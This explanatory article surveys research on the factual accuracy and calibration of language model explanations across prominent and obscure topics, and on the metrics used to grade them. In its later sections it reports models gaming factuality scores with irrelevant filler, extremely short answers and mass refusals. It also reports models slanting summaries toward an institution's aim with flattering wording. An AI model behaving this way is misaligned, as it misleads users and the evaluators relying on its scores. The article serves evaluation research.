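# How accurate and well calibrated are language model explanations of well-known and obscure topics?

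## What does it mean for an explanation to be accurate and calibrated?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting one small piece at a time. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them to explain almost anything, including subjects on which very little has been written. Their answers look much alike whether the subject is well known or obscure. In *The Chronicles of RIDIC* (2026), Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 describe rivers. Its answers averaged about twelve sentences for the rivers with the most-read Wikipedia pages and about ten for those with the least-read.

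An explanation's accuracy depends on how many of its statements are right and how much of what matters it leaves out. It is well calibrated if the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the statements it presents as 80% certain should be right.

### How a model comes to state facts

Developers first train a model on a very large collection of text, a stage called pretraining. The training software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and has the model assign a probability to every token that might come next. The software then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the token that actually follows more probable. A model will predict the end of "The Rio Grande rises in southern Colorado" better if its weights link the river with Colorado, so training creates such links even though nothing in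 the procedure marks a sentence as a fact. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights without looking anything up. A model answers closed-book when it has neither a search tool nor supplied documents.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a small model on invented biographies and tracked how it learned the facts in them. Each person had six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer, and the researchers tested the model with wordings it had not seen for that person. The model first learned general statistics, such as which universities were common. Its performance then stalled before it learned which university each person had attended, and the stall lasted longer when the biographies covered more people. A model that has learned only the general statistics can still name a plausible university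 for someone it knows nothing about, which is one reason fluent wording is poor evidence of knowledge.

A model may also store a fact but fail to produce it on demand. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, count a fact as encoded if a model can supply it in the context where the fact probably appeared in its training data, for example by completing the original Wikipedia passage. Recall is the ability to produce the stored fact in answer to an ordinary question. A model may correctly say that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to name the famous band that played its first gig there.

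How often a fact appears in a model's training text depends on what people choose to write about. A few subjects are covered repeatedly in news, textbooks and fan pages, while most get only a passing mention. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, describe the resulting distribution as roughly a power law, with especially sparse coverage for languages with little text online and for regions whose archives were put online late. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, studied 65,026 scholarly concepts and found that frequency is inversely proportional to rank raised to the power 1.23, so the hundredth most common concept appears about 290 times less often than the first. Each appearance is one chance to adjust the model's weights, so the expected adjustment towards a given fact is proportional to its share of the text.

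Pretraining produces a model that continues documents. Developers then train it on example conversations and on ratings of its answers, so that it responds to questions, keeps to a certain tone and declines some requests. This later training mostly changes how the model uses what it has already stored, and it is a poor way to add facts. Zucchet and colleagues found that training their model on new individuals quickly corrupted what it had stored about the old ones. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a similar loss after twenty successive additions to a model's weights. The model could no longer answer questions about some of the earlier facts, although the original statements of those facts kept a median 69% of their gain in log-probability from training. According to Badhe and colleagues, penalties for wrong answers during this later training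 can also teach a model to hedge or decline when a question is obscure and it knows little about the topic.

### Prominence, and three rivers

Prominence is how much people have written about a subject. Nobody can count that directly, so researchers use proxies. The closest is the number of documents in the training corpus that mention the subject, but most developers keep their corpora private, and mentions are hard to count when subjects share a name. English Wikipedia, for example, has eight Colorado Rivers. Even an exact count would not be enough to predict what a model knows. In an analysis from *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing a model's knowledge back to its pretraining data, frequency alone did not fully explain which facts a model learned and forgot. When a fact first appears in training and how the text refers to its subject may also matter.

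Wikipedia page views are the usual substitute for a measure of how much has been written about a subject, because anyone can obtain them. But they measure reading, and a storm in the news can draw millions of readers before anyone has written much about it. Page views also depend on the language. Braslavski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between English and Chinese page views for rivers, but only 0.16 for natural disasters. The number of links from other Wikipedia articles tracks writing more closely, but a link from a bare list counts as much as one from a long discussion. Another option is to count the statements that involve a subject in Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, but bulk imports distort the count. Wikidata held 426,449 rivers, fewer than a tenth of them with an English Wikipedia page, probably because someone had imported a whole gazetteer.

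For academic topics, Smith and colleagues counted scholarly works in the OpenAlex catalogue. Their topics ranged from climate change, with about 1,200,000 works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. This count ignores writing outside scholarship. It also mixes two quantities, since a topic with more papers has its facts repeated more often but also has more facts to know. These proxies are not interchangeable. Among rivers, page views, page edits and incoming links on English Wikipedia all correlated above 0.7, but the pattern differed for disasters and for cars, so the choice of proxy can change which subjects count as obscure.

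Researchers commonly rank a collection of subjects by one of these measures and divide the ranking into a head, a torso and a tail. Braslavski and colleagues set the divisions so that each tier drew a third of the collection's page views in 2024, which put only 81 of the 40,914 rivers in the head. The tiers are comparable only within a collection. Pages on car models averaged roughly 47,000 views that year and pages on rivers roughly 1,500, so a car in the tail may well have more readers than a river in the torso.

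One river from each tier gives an idea of the range:

- The Rio Grande (head) runs 1,896 miles from Colorado to the Gulf of Mexico and forms the border between Texas and Mexico. Several South American rivers share its name.
- The Medjerda (torso) rises in north-eastern Algeria and flows for about 450 kilometres to the Gulf of Tunis. It is the longest river in Tunisia.
- The Pequonnock (tail) is less than 17 miles long and lies entirely in Connecticut. One letter separates its name from that of the Pequannock River in New Jersey.

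Even the Pequonnock is better documented than most rivers. It has a full Wikipedia article and an official management plan, whereas more than 385,000 rivers in Wikidata have no English article. Braslavski and colleagues also left out very short articles, because they would have had nothing to check the models' answers against.

### Why an explanation is more than its sentences

A question such as "How long is the Medjerda River?" calls for one fact, which a grader (the person or model that decides whether an answer is right) can compare with a reference. A model asked to explain the Medjerda has to select facts, connect them and decide how much space to give each, and any of these choices can mislead readers. For example, an explanation might say, "In 1973 a great flood pushed the Medjerda out of its bed. Engineers dug a canal to carry off floodwater, and the river now runs through it." Every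 statement is true, but most readers will infer that engineers dug the canal because of that flood, when the canal already existed and the river moved into it.

Readers ordinarily infer more than a sentence states. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) discusses a sentence saying that John fought with Marilyn and chose to end their relationship. Readers assume that the fight came first, and usually that it caused his decision. If John had decided before the fight, the sentence misleads them without containing a falsehood.

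Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, produced such texts from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. They shuffled the events in each summary and had a model write the new order as a continuous story. Human reviewers checked a sample and found that the events themselves were almost always unchanged. The researchers then tested whether automatic checkers could tell the original summaries from the shuffled ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation. FActScore, a widely used method that checks each statement by itself, scored 50.45. The best checker, a small OpenAI model that read the whole text, scored 64.23. Newer models would presumably do better when reading the whole text, but they would not help a method that checks each statement by itself, because the true and misleading versions contain the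 same statements.

Selection and emphasis raise the same difficulty. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) treats a set of true facts as misleading if it would probably leave a reader with a significantly wrong understanding of an event. Losing caveats or counterevidence can be enough, even if much of the other content remains. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave twelve model configurations three favourable and three adverse facts about a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product. They asked for a neutral summary, then for one that served an institution's aim. The models rarely dropped facts to suit the aim, but they moved the favourable ones forward and described both kinds in more flattering language. The experiment gives some idea of how far a summary can be slanted using the same true facts. It does not establish how often everyday answers are slanted, because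 an ordinary request for an explanation carries no such aim.

### Claims, precision and coverage

To grade an explanation, researchers break it into claims, which are single statements that a grader can check separately. GPT-5's answers about rivers were about ten sentences long and contained about 28 claims each. Factual precision is the share of an explanation's claims that the evidence supports. This measure is only as reliable as the evidence, and sources can disagree. Braslavski and colleagues found that Wikipedia listed the Chicago River as 156 miles long, while Wikidata listed it as 1.6 miles.

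The table below splits an invented answer about the Pequonnock River into claims and gives a confidence for each. A model can state its confidence itself, or researchers can derive it from the model's token probabilities or from repeated answers. The verdicts are based on the Pequonnock River Initiative's *Pequonnock River Watershed Based Plan* (2011), which three local governments commissioned.

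| Claim | Confidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The river lies in south-western Connecticut | 90% | right |
| It begins in the town of Monroe | 90% | right |
| It flows through Trumbull | 90% | right |
| It reaches the sea at Bridgeport Harbor | 90% | right |
| Its watershed covers about 80 square miles | 90% | wrong (about 29) |
| Flooding is common along it | 60% | right |
| Its lowest stretch is tidal | 60% | right |
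| All of it met water quality standards in 2011 | 60% | wrong (about 80% did not) |
| Its general course is south-west | 60% | wrong (south-south-east) |
| The tributary Island Brook joins it in Monroe | 60% | wrong (in Bridgeport) |

Six of the ten claims are correct, so factual precision is 60%. Coverage is the share of the relevant facts that a text states, so measuring it requires someone to decide which facts are relevant. If a reader listed twelve relevant facts about the Pequonnock and the six correct claims matched six of them, coverage would be 50%. Many papers call coverage "recall", which is confusing because the same word describes retrieving stored facts.

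Abstention means declining to answer, or leaving out a claim, for lack of knowledge. It usually raises precision and lowers coverage. If the model had left out its five less confident claims, precision would have risen from 60% to 80%, and coverage would have dropped from six of the twelve entries to four. An answer with only the first line would have perfect precision but be nearly useless as an explanation.

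### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. The most common measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts claims into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

ECE = Σ (claims in group ÷ all claims) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

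In the table, four of the five claims at 90% are right, a gap of 0.10. Two of the five at 60% are right, a gap of 0.20. Each group holds half the claims, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. Both gaps show overconfidence. Ten claims are far too few for a real estimate, and the result depends partly on the boundaries between groups.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, needs no groups. It counts a right claim as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and averages the squared distance between the confidence and that outcome:

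Brier score = (1 ÷ number of claims) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

A correct claim made with 90% confidence gets a penalty of 0.01, and a wrong one gets 0.81. At 60% confidence, the penalties are 0.16 and 0.36. The total is 4 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 2.25, and dividing by the ten claims gives a score of 0.225. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

Now suppose that another model makes the same ten claims and gives each one 60% confidence. Six of the ten are right, so its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't help a reader find the four errors. The model lacks discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates right claims from wrong ones, regardless of the exact percentages. A standard measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Zheng and colleagues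 used the same scale, in percent, for their checkers. The uniform model scores 0.50, the same as guessing at random. The model in the table scores 17 out of 24, or 0.71, despite its worse calibration. It also has the better Brier score, which reflects both calibration and discrimination, at 0.225 compared with 0.24 for the uniform model.

Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor discrimination. If other graded answers had shown that this model's 90% claims are right about 80% of the time and its 60% claims about 40% of the time, its claims could be relabelled to match. That would reduce its ECE on the ten claims to zero and its Brier score to 0.20, without changing its discrimination. Relabelling can't help the uniform model, because it gives every claim the same label. A reader with time to check only five of the ten claims would catch three of the four errors by starting with the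 least confident claims in the table. With the uniform model, the reader would have to choose five at random and would catch two errors on average.

An average can hide a difference between subjects in the same way. Accuracy falls as subjects become more obscure, but a model's confidence may not. For example, a model might assign 75% confidence to every claim about the Rio Grande and the Pequonnock, but be right 90% of the time about the Rio Grande and 60% of the time about the Pequonnock. If there are equal numbers of claims about each river, its ECE is zero, although its confidence is 15 points too low for the Rio Grande and 15 points too high for the Pequonnock.

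## How is the accuracy of an explanation measured?

To calculate precision or calibration, someone has to decide which claims are right. People can do this, but slowly. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers about $4 to check each short biography written by a language model. The biographies contained 26 to 41 claims on average. At $4 each, checking the 6,500 biographies in a later comparison would have cost about $26,000, so the researchers automated the work. Most later methods follow their design.

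### Checking claims one at a time

Suppose that a model wrote this about the Medjerda:

> The Medjerda is the longest river in Tunisia and the country's lifeline. It rises in north-eastern Algeria and flows for about 450 kilometres to the Gulf of Gabès. Villagers on its lower course once raced boats on it every spring.

A language model splits the explanation into claims. It then rewrites each one to stand alone, because a grader who sees only "It rises in north-eastern Algeria" can't tell which river the sentence is about. A search program retrieves passages that might be relevant to each claim. A grader, usually another language model, compares the claim with the passages and gives a verdict. The final score is the average of the verdicts.

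| Claim | What the search finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Medjerda is the longest river in Tunisia | pages that agree | supported |
| The Medjerda is Tunisia's lifeline | nothing that could settle it | opinion |
| The Medjerda rises in north-eastern Algeria | pages that agree | supported |
| The Medjerda is about 450 kilometres long | pages that agree | supported |
| The Medjerda flows into the Gulf of Gabès | pages naming the Gulf of Tunis | contradicted |
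| Villagers on the lower Medjerda once raced boats every spring | nothing either way | undecided |

A text's FActScore is its factual precision, the percentage of its claims that a chosen source, such as Wikipedia, supports. If the source supports 3 of 6 claims, the score is 50%. A model's overall score is the average over the texts it writes, excluding prompts it declines. The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they come fairly close to meeting these conditions. Explanations of causes or controversies often don't meet them.

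The researchers compared the automatic scores with the freelancers' judgments on biographies of 183 people written by three AI systems. With the best grader for each system, the average automatic score was within two percentage points of the average human score. These averages can hide grading errors, because a wrongly accepted claim cancels out a wrongly rejected one. The grader that worked best for ChatGPT's biographies also scored those of Perplexity AI, a system with web search, about 10 points too low.

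### What later methods changed

In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, which checks claims against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia. They also introduced LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that call for long answers on 38 topics. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why wider evidence helps. A biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty correctly named Taylor Hackford as the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, but FActScore rejected the claim because it appears on the film's Wikipedia page and not on Flaherty's. SAFE also rewrites claims so that each can be understood on its own, removes those it classes as irrelevant, and by default runs five searches for each remaining claim.

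Precision alone favours an answer of one safe sentence, so Wei and colleagues added a score that also rewards the number of supported claims. If a text makes T claims and the evidence supports S of them:

P = S ÷ T

R = min(S ÷ K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

K is the number of supported claims an explanation needs for full marks on R. R is only a rough substitute for coverage, because it depends on the number of supported claims and not on whether they are the ones a reader needs.

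In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected that both earlier methods try to check everything, including figures of speech and personal opinions. VeriScore extracts only claims about an event or state that evidence could confirm or refute. It processes each sentence with its neighbours so that the claims make sense on their own from the start, then uses each claim as a Google query. When three annotators compared its lists of claims with SAFE's, they preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. Researchers still use VeriScore; *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for example, runs it with GPT-5 as the grader.

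VeriScore would not count the Medjerda paragraph's remark about a lifeline, which raises precision to 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. F1@K also depends on K, which Song and colleagues set to the median number of claims in the answers they are comparing. If K is 4, R is 0.75 and F1@K is 0.67, but if K is 10, R falls to 0.30 and F1@K to 0.40. The same paragraph's score can therefore vary greatly with the number of claims in the other answers.

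The next table shows how often each method's verdicts matched those of human annotators. It includes BAFE, Zhao and colleagues' own method, which checks Wikipedia first and runs one web search for any claim that Wikipedia doesn't support.

| Method | Evidence | Agreement with people | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Wikipedia | 70% | $0.02 |
| SAFE | five Google searches per claim | 84% | $0.49 |
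| BAFE | Wikipedia, then one Google search | 89% | $0.07 |
| VeriScore | one Google search per claim | 84% | about $2.60 |

The first three agreement figures come from Zhao and colleagues, whose annotators had full internet access and labelled 786 claims from biographies. *MAD-Fact* (2025) cites 72% agreement between SAFE and crowdsourced annotators, and says SAFE was judged right in 76 of 100 sampled disagreements. VeriScore's figure comes from an audit by Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*. It covers only the claims on which two annotators agreed, which were 78% of those they both labelled. The cost given for VeriScore is for the original version, which used OpenAI's models. Song and colleagues also trained smaller open models that do the same job much more cheaply.

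None of these methods identifies the facts that an answer leaves out. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, do this by building a list of facts that a good answer should include. Their program retrieves documents about the question, extracts facts from them and merges duplicates. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and from 1 to 5 for salience, or how central it is to the subject. The ratings determine the fact's importance:

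importance = α × (relevance − 1) ÷ 4 + β × (salience − 1) ÷ 4

weighted coverage = total importance of the facts covered ÷ total importance of all listed facts

The weights α and β set how much each rating counts. With both at 1, a list for the Medjerda might look like this:

| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance | In the paragraph? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is the longest river in Tunisia | 5 | 5 | 2.00 | yes |
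| It reaches the sea at the Gulf of Tunis | 5 | 4 | 1.75 | no |
| It rises in north-eastern Algeria | 4 | 4 | 1.50 | yes |
| It is about 450 kilometres long | 4 | 4 | 1.50 | yes |
| Its lower course runs through a flood canal | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | no |

The paragraph covers three of the five facts, or 60%. Weighting the facts by importance raises coverage to 67% (5 ÷ 7.5), because one of the missing facts is fairly unimportant.

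Jafari and colleagues found that models covered a few very important facts better than the full list. They report no comparison with human graders, so it is unclear whether people would choose or weight the facts the same way. They also conclude that models do much better on precision than on coverage, but on LongFact, three of the six models had higher coverage than precision.

### How stable are the scores?

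Developers also use these scores to train models, which can reward the models for exploiting any weakness in the scores. Amatya and colleagues' audit was part of a larger study, published in October 2026, that retested five methods for training models to be more factual. None of the original results held up in full. The researchers then applied all five methods to one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and compared them on short questions, biographies and general requests for information.

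Almost nothing improved significantly on the original model. One exception was a gain of 0.017 in F1@K on biographies, after a grader removed irrelevant claims. Another was an increase in precision for a method whose biographies had shrunk to about three words. The study used a small model and less training than the original papers, so the full methods may still work better on larger models. Its findings about the scores are more general, because many come from scoring the same answers in different ways.

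Factuality scores can count true but irrelevant claims as successes. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model trained to maximise supported claims replied that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. The answer scored 0.93 out of 1 for factuality. About two fifths of the biographies contained such filler, except with the method that gave very short answers. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general requests. The problem may be worse for obscure subjects, where a model that knows little can still make safe statements about the wider category.

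The choice of evidence had an even larger effect. When the researchers checked the biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the original model's precision fell from 35% to 14%, and the ranking of the training methods changed. Jafari and colleagues reported 8% for the same model, using a different set of biographies and their own selection of Wikipedia passages.

The score also depends on which models are used to set K. For biographies, different pools of models produced values of K from 5 to 29. Raising K from 5 to 29 lowered the original model's F1@K from 0.44 to 0.33, even though its answers were the same. Claim extraction also varies between runs. Two runs of VeriScore extracted the same list of claims from fewer than half of the answers.

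A score that leaves out refusals can rise while a model becomes less useful. On 500 short factual questions, one method raised a model's accuracy on the questions it attempted from 2.0% to 5.7%. But the share of questions the model declined rose from 10% to 93%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

The audit also found that VeriScore was too strict. Where the two annotators agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. The other rejected claims, about a third, had support in the search results that VeriScore had used, so its precision figures are probably too low.

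### False or only undocumented?

FActScore and VeriScore label the Medjerda paragraph's claims about the Gulf of Gabès and the boat races as unsupported, so both count against the model. The river doesn't reach the Gulf of Gabès, but the villagers may well have raced boats. Treating false and unverified claims alike can distort comparisons between prominent and obscure subjects, because measured precision may fall when the model makes more errors, when less evidence is available, or both.

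For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5 mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from what it had learned in training, starting with the engineer Vannevar Bush and following links in each article to new subjects. A grader then compared claims from a sample of the articles with the Wikipedia page on the same subject, if there was one. Subjects more links away from Bush were less likely to have a Wikipedia page, though the number of links is only an indirect measure of obscurity.

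| Links from Vannevar Bush | Subjects on Wikipedia | Supported | Contradicted | Undecided | Possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94% | 2% | 4% | 94–98% |
| 3 | 84% | 80% | 1% | 19% | 80–99% |
| 6 | 51% | 56% | 1% | 43% | 56–99% |

The last column follows from the three before it. Assuming the grader's other verdicts are right, accuracy is at the bottom of the range if every undecided claim is false and at the top if every one is true. The range widens from 4 points to 43, so even a large change in the model's real accuracy could go unnoticed.

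Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model remains accurate on more obscure subjects and that only the evidence for checking its claims becomes scarcer. Their data are equally consistent with a model that invents more as subjects become more obscure. An invented detail about an obscure person will seldom contradict Wikipedia, because Wikipedia has so little information about that person. Their precision measure excludes undecided claims and falls only from 97.9% to 96.5% as subjects become more obscure. If those claims are counted as errors, it falls from 94% to 56%. Neither measure can establish how often the model was right.

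Human graders have the same problem. Song and colleagues had annotators check 320 claims from models' answers against Google results. The annotators found 55% supported, 3% contradicted and 42% undecided.

A source's failure to mention a claim can be evidence that the claim is false. In Min and colleagues' study, a model listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the actress Julia Faye's notable films, but neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's mentions the other. Film pages normally name the main cast, so the claim is probably false. A model also wrote that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities. His page doesn't mention any donations, but it could easily have omitted them. An omission is weaker evidence when the source is less complete, and sources on obscure subjects are often very incomplete.

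A separate label for undecided claims at least shows how often a grader cannot reach a verdict. The grader in *ElementCheck* (2026) can label a claim "not enough evidence", although this label also covers claims on which sources conflict. Searching more widely helps, but it can still leave many claims undecided. Saeed and Razniewski searched 133 vetted websites for 433 subjects that had no Wikipedia page. They found usable evidence on 311 of the subjects, but 42% of the claims about those subjects remained undecided.

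To get a better estimate, someone would have to check a random sample of the undecided claims against books, archives or local records. If half of the sampled claims six links from Bush were true, accuracy at that distance would be about 56% + 0.5 × 43%, or 78%. This would be slow, but the sample could be much smaller than the full set of claims.

Limited evidence can also make a model look better than it is. If a program finds only three facts about a river, an answer that states all three gets a perfect coverage score, even if a local historian could list thirty.

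### Namesakes and weak graders

An explanation can score too high if it mixes up subjects that share a name. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a biography that confused two men named Dick Hanley, a swimmer and an American football figure, and gave one man's year of birth and the other's year of death. Wikipedia supported each claim for one man or the other, so the biography had a FActScore of 100%. The risk is greater for an obscure subject with a famous namesake, because a search will mostly return pages about the famous one.

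Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person, then checks each group against the one Wikipedia page that fits it best. They tested it on biographies for 500 ambiguous names, each shared by 4.6 people on average. For two open models, human annotators using D-FActScore's rules gave scores 8 to 16 points below FActScore. Newer models may confuse namesakes less often, but checking each claim separately would still miss it when they do.

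Graders also make mistakes, especially when they have no evidence to read. Min and colleagues asked ChatGPT to judge claims from biographies it had written, without giving it any retrieved passages. It estimated their precision at 90%, while people put it at 58%. With passages from Wikipedia, its estimate fell to 65%. Newer graders know more, but they probably know least about the same obscure subjects as the models they grade. They therefore need evidence most for those subjects, which also have the least evidence available.

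Even unbiased grading mistakes can make differences between subjects look smaller. For example, a grader might wrongly reject 10% of true claims and wrongly accept 10% of false ones. If a model is right 95% of the time about prominent subjects, its measured precision will be 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%. If it is right 60% of the time about obscure subjects, its measured precision will be 58%. The grader's mistakes therefore reduce the gap from 35 points to 28.

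Researchers usually estimate a grader's error rate by having people review some of its verdicts. In Saeed and Razniewski's study, one annotator reviewed 99 verdicts, 33 of each type. After the annotator's corrections, only 24 claims counted as contradicted. The annotator saw each verdict before deciding whether to agree, which may have made agreement more likely.

### What a count of claims misses

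The connection between facts is often the most important part of an explanation, and it is the hardest part to check. Song and colleagues discuss a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's win at a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A grader can confirm the win and the reputation separately without confirming that the win strengthened the reputation. Checking the sentence as a whole preserves the connection, but search results may not mention the win and the reputation together, so the grader is likely to leave the claim undecided.

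A wrong order of events can also suggest a false cause. Claim-based checkers performed little better than chance on Zheng and colleagues' reshuffled stories. Their own checker, DoveScore, checks each fact and compares the order of events in the text with the order in the source. It beat earlier claim-based checkers by more than 8%. However, it needs a source that gives the correct order, which may not exist for an obscure subject.

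Precision also fails to capture omissions and emphasis. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that describes her removal from the line of succession but never explains how she returned to it and became queen. Its precision is high because almost everything in it is correct. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) tested this weakness in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* by making small changes that removed or falsified key information in answers to 6,733 queries. Existing scores were insensitive to these changes, while scores that weighted claims by relevance and importance detected them more reliably.

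Repetition, by contrast, can inflate a score. Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore counted near-identical claims separately. In one biography, it gave credit twice for the claim that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader.

The length of an answer also affects its measured accuracy. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of various lengths and found that precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. To test whether early mistakes were causing later ones, they put errors into the opening sentence, but precision in the rest of the biography didn't fall. Their best explanation is that the model starts with what it knows well and becomes less reliable as that knowledge runs out. A model that writes less may therefore seem more knowledgeable, so a fair comparison needs answers of similar length.

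### Judgements by experts and readers

An expert rubric lists what a good explanation of a topic should and shouldn't contain, with points for each item. A hydrologist writing a rubric for the Medjerda River might award three points for explaining that the lower river now runs through a flood canal, and subtract four for implying that engineers dug the canal in response to the 1973 flood. A misleading explanation would lose points even if each sentence in it were true.

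If a rubric takes an expert two hours to write, 200 topics would take 400 hours, although a model or a non-specialist could then apply the rubrics to any number of answers. A rubric misses errors that its author didn't anticipate. Experts may disagree about what matters, and an obscure topic may have few experts or none.

In pairwise judgement, an expert reads two explanations of the same topic and chooses the better one. This is quicker than writing a rubric, and the expert can consider emphasis, clarity and missing caveats without defining them in advance. But the result is only a ranking, so a poor explanation can beat a worse one, and the win rate doesn't show how many errors either contains. Judges may also reward length or fluent writing, particularly if they don't know the topic well enough to notice mistakes. To judge an obscure topic properly, they may have to look up most of the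 claims, which would take up much of the time saved.

Using a language model as the judge is cheaper but adds another source of variation. For one of the methods they retested, Amatya and colleagues measured a win rate of 38% against a standard version of the model, whereas the original researchers had reported 51%. The retest used a newer judge and some substitute components, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

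A more direct approach is to test what readers learn. Researchers can randomly assign people to read one of two explanations, or none, and then ask them questions. For example, asking readers why engineers dug the Medjerda canal would show whether an explanation had misled them. The test should include plausible wrong answers, because people can learn a false claim as easily as a true one. It should also ask readers to apply what they learned, since they may remember a sentence without understanding it.

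Testing readers has one advantage for obscure subjects, because most readers start with little knowledge of them. But the test's writer still needs to know the right answers, so the test can't check undocumented claims. The test also needs many participants. If about half of the readers answer a question correctly, a comparison with 100 people in each group has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 770 people in each group, just to compare one pair of explanations.

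## How much worse are explanations of obscure topics?

Researchers first measured the effect of obscurity with short factual questions. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The researchers also trained a smaller model with and without the documents relevant to certain questions. Removing these documents lowered accuracy most on questions that had many of them, so the documents probably account for much of the difference. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) ranked the subjects of about 14,000 questions by Wikipedia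 page views. On the 4,000 questions with the least-viewed subjects, three models scored only 15% to 19%. Some of those correct answers were probably guesses, because a person's nationality can often be guessed from their name.

In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) gave language models about 18,000 questions and told them to answer "unsure" if they lacked confidence. GPT-4's correct answers fell from 40% for well-known ("head") subjects to 19% for obscure ("tail") ones. Its wrong answers also fell, from 23% to 16%, because it declined 65% of the tail questions and only 36% of the head questions. Among the questions it attempted, however, the share it got wrong rose from 37% to 46%. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, declined slightly more than half of the questions in both tiers, and its wrong answers rose from 30% to 39%. A model can therefore respond to an obscure subject by making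 more errors, saying less, or both. These models are long out of date, but newer ones differ in the same way when they write longer answers.

### Rivers, disasters and cars

Braslavski and colleagues asked GPT-5 and two small open models to describe 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models. They checked each claim against the subject's own Wikipedia page, then repeated the check with added evidence from the pages that a Wikipedia search for the subject returned. The table gives the results for GPT-5 in English. The number of unsupported claims is approximate because it is the product of two averages.

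| Subjects | Tier | Claims per answer | Precision | Unsupported claims per answer | Precision with extra evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | head | 30 | 74% | 8 | 66% |
| Rivers | torso | 29 | 63% | 11 | 60% |
| Rivers | tail | 27 | 50% | 14 | 53% |
| Disasters | head | 25 | 88% | 3 | 76% |
| Disasters | torso | 28 | 85% | 4 | 72% |
| Disasters | tail | 25 | 63% | 9 | 62% |
| Cars | head | 27 | 77% | 6 | 67% |
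| Cars | torso | 29 | 72% | 8 | 64% |
| Cars | tail | 27 | 63% | 10 | 59% |

GPT-5 made only about three fewer claims about a tail river than about a head river, but the number of unsupported claims rose from about 8 to 14. The small models did worse, with precision on rivers falling from 58% to 25% for Llama 3 8B and from 61% to 27% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Descriptions of less-read rivers and disasters also used a narrower vocabulary for the same amount of text. The models may have fallen back on statements that suit almost any river, but the researchers didn't test this.

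The extra evidence roughly halves the gap between prominent and obscure subjects. For rivers, it shrinks from 24 points to 13. Some of this is a real correction. For example, GPT-5 wrote that Tropical Storm Edouard had brought localised flooding, and the grader found support for this only when it had more than the storm's own page. But most of the change comes from lower scores for prominent subjects, and extra pages can't make true claims false. The grader was an 8-billion-parameter model that saw only the five paragraphs ranked most relevant to each claim, so the extra pages probably displaced better paragraphs or confused it. Precision is lower for obscure subjects in both columns, but neither column reliably measures the size of the drop.

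River lengths provide a check that doesn't depend on the grader. The researchers extracted the length from each description and compared it with the figure in Wikidata.

| Model | Average error, head | Average error, torso | Average error, tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10% | 4% | 17% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7% | 11% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3% | 21% | 80% |

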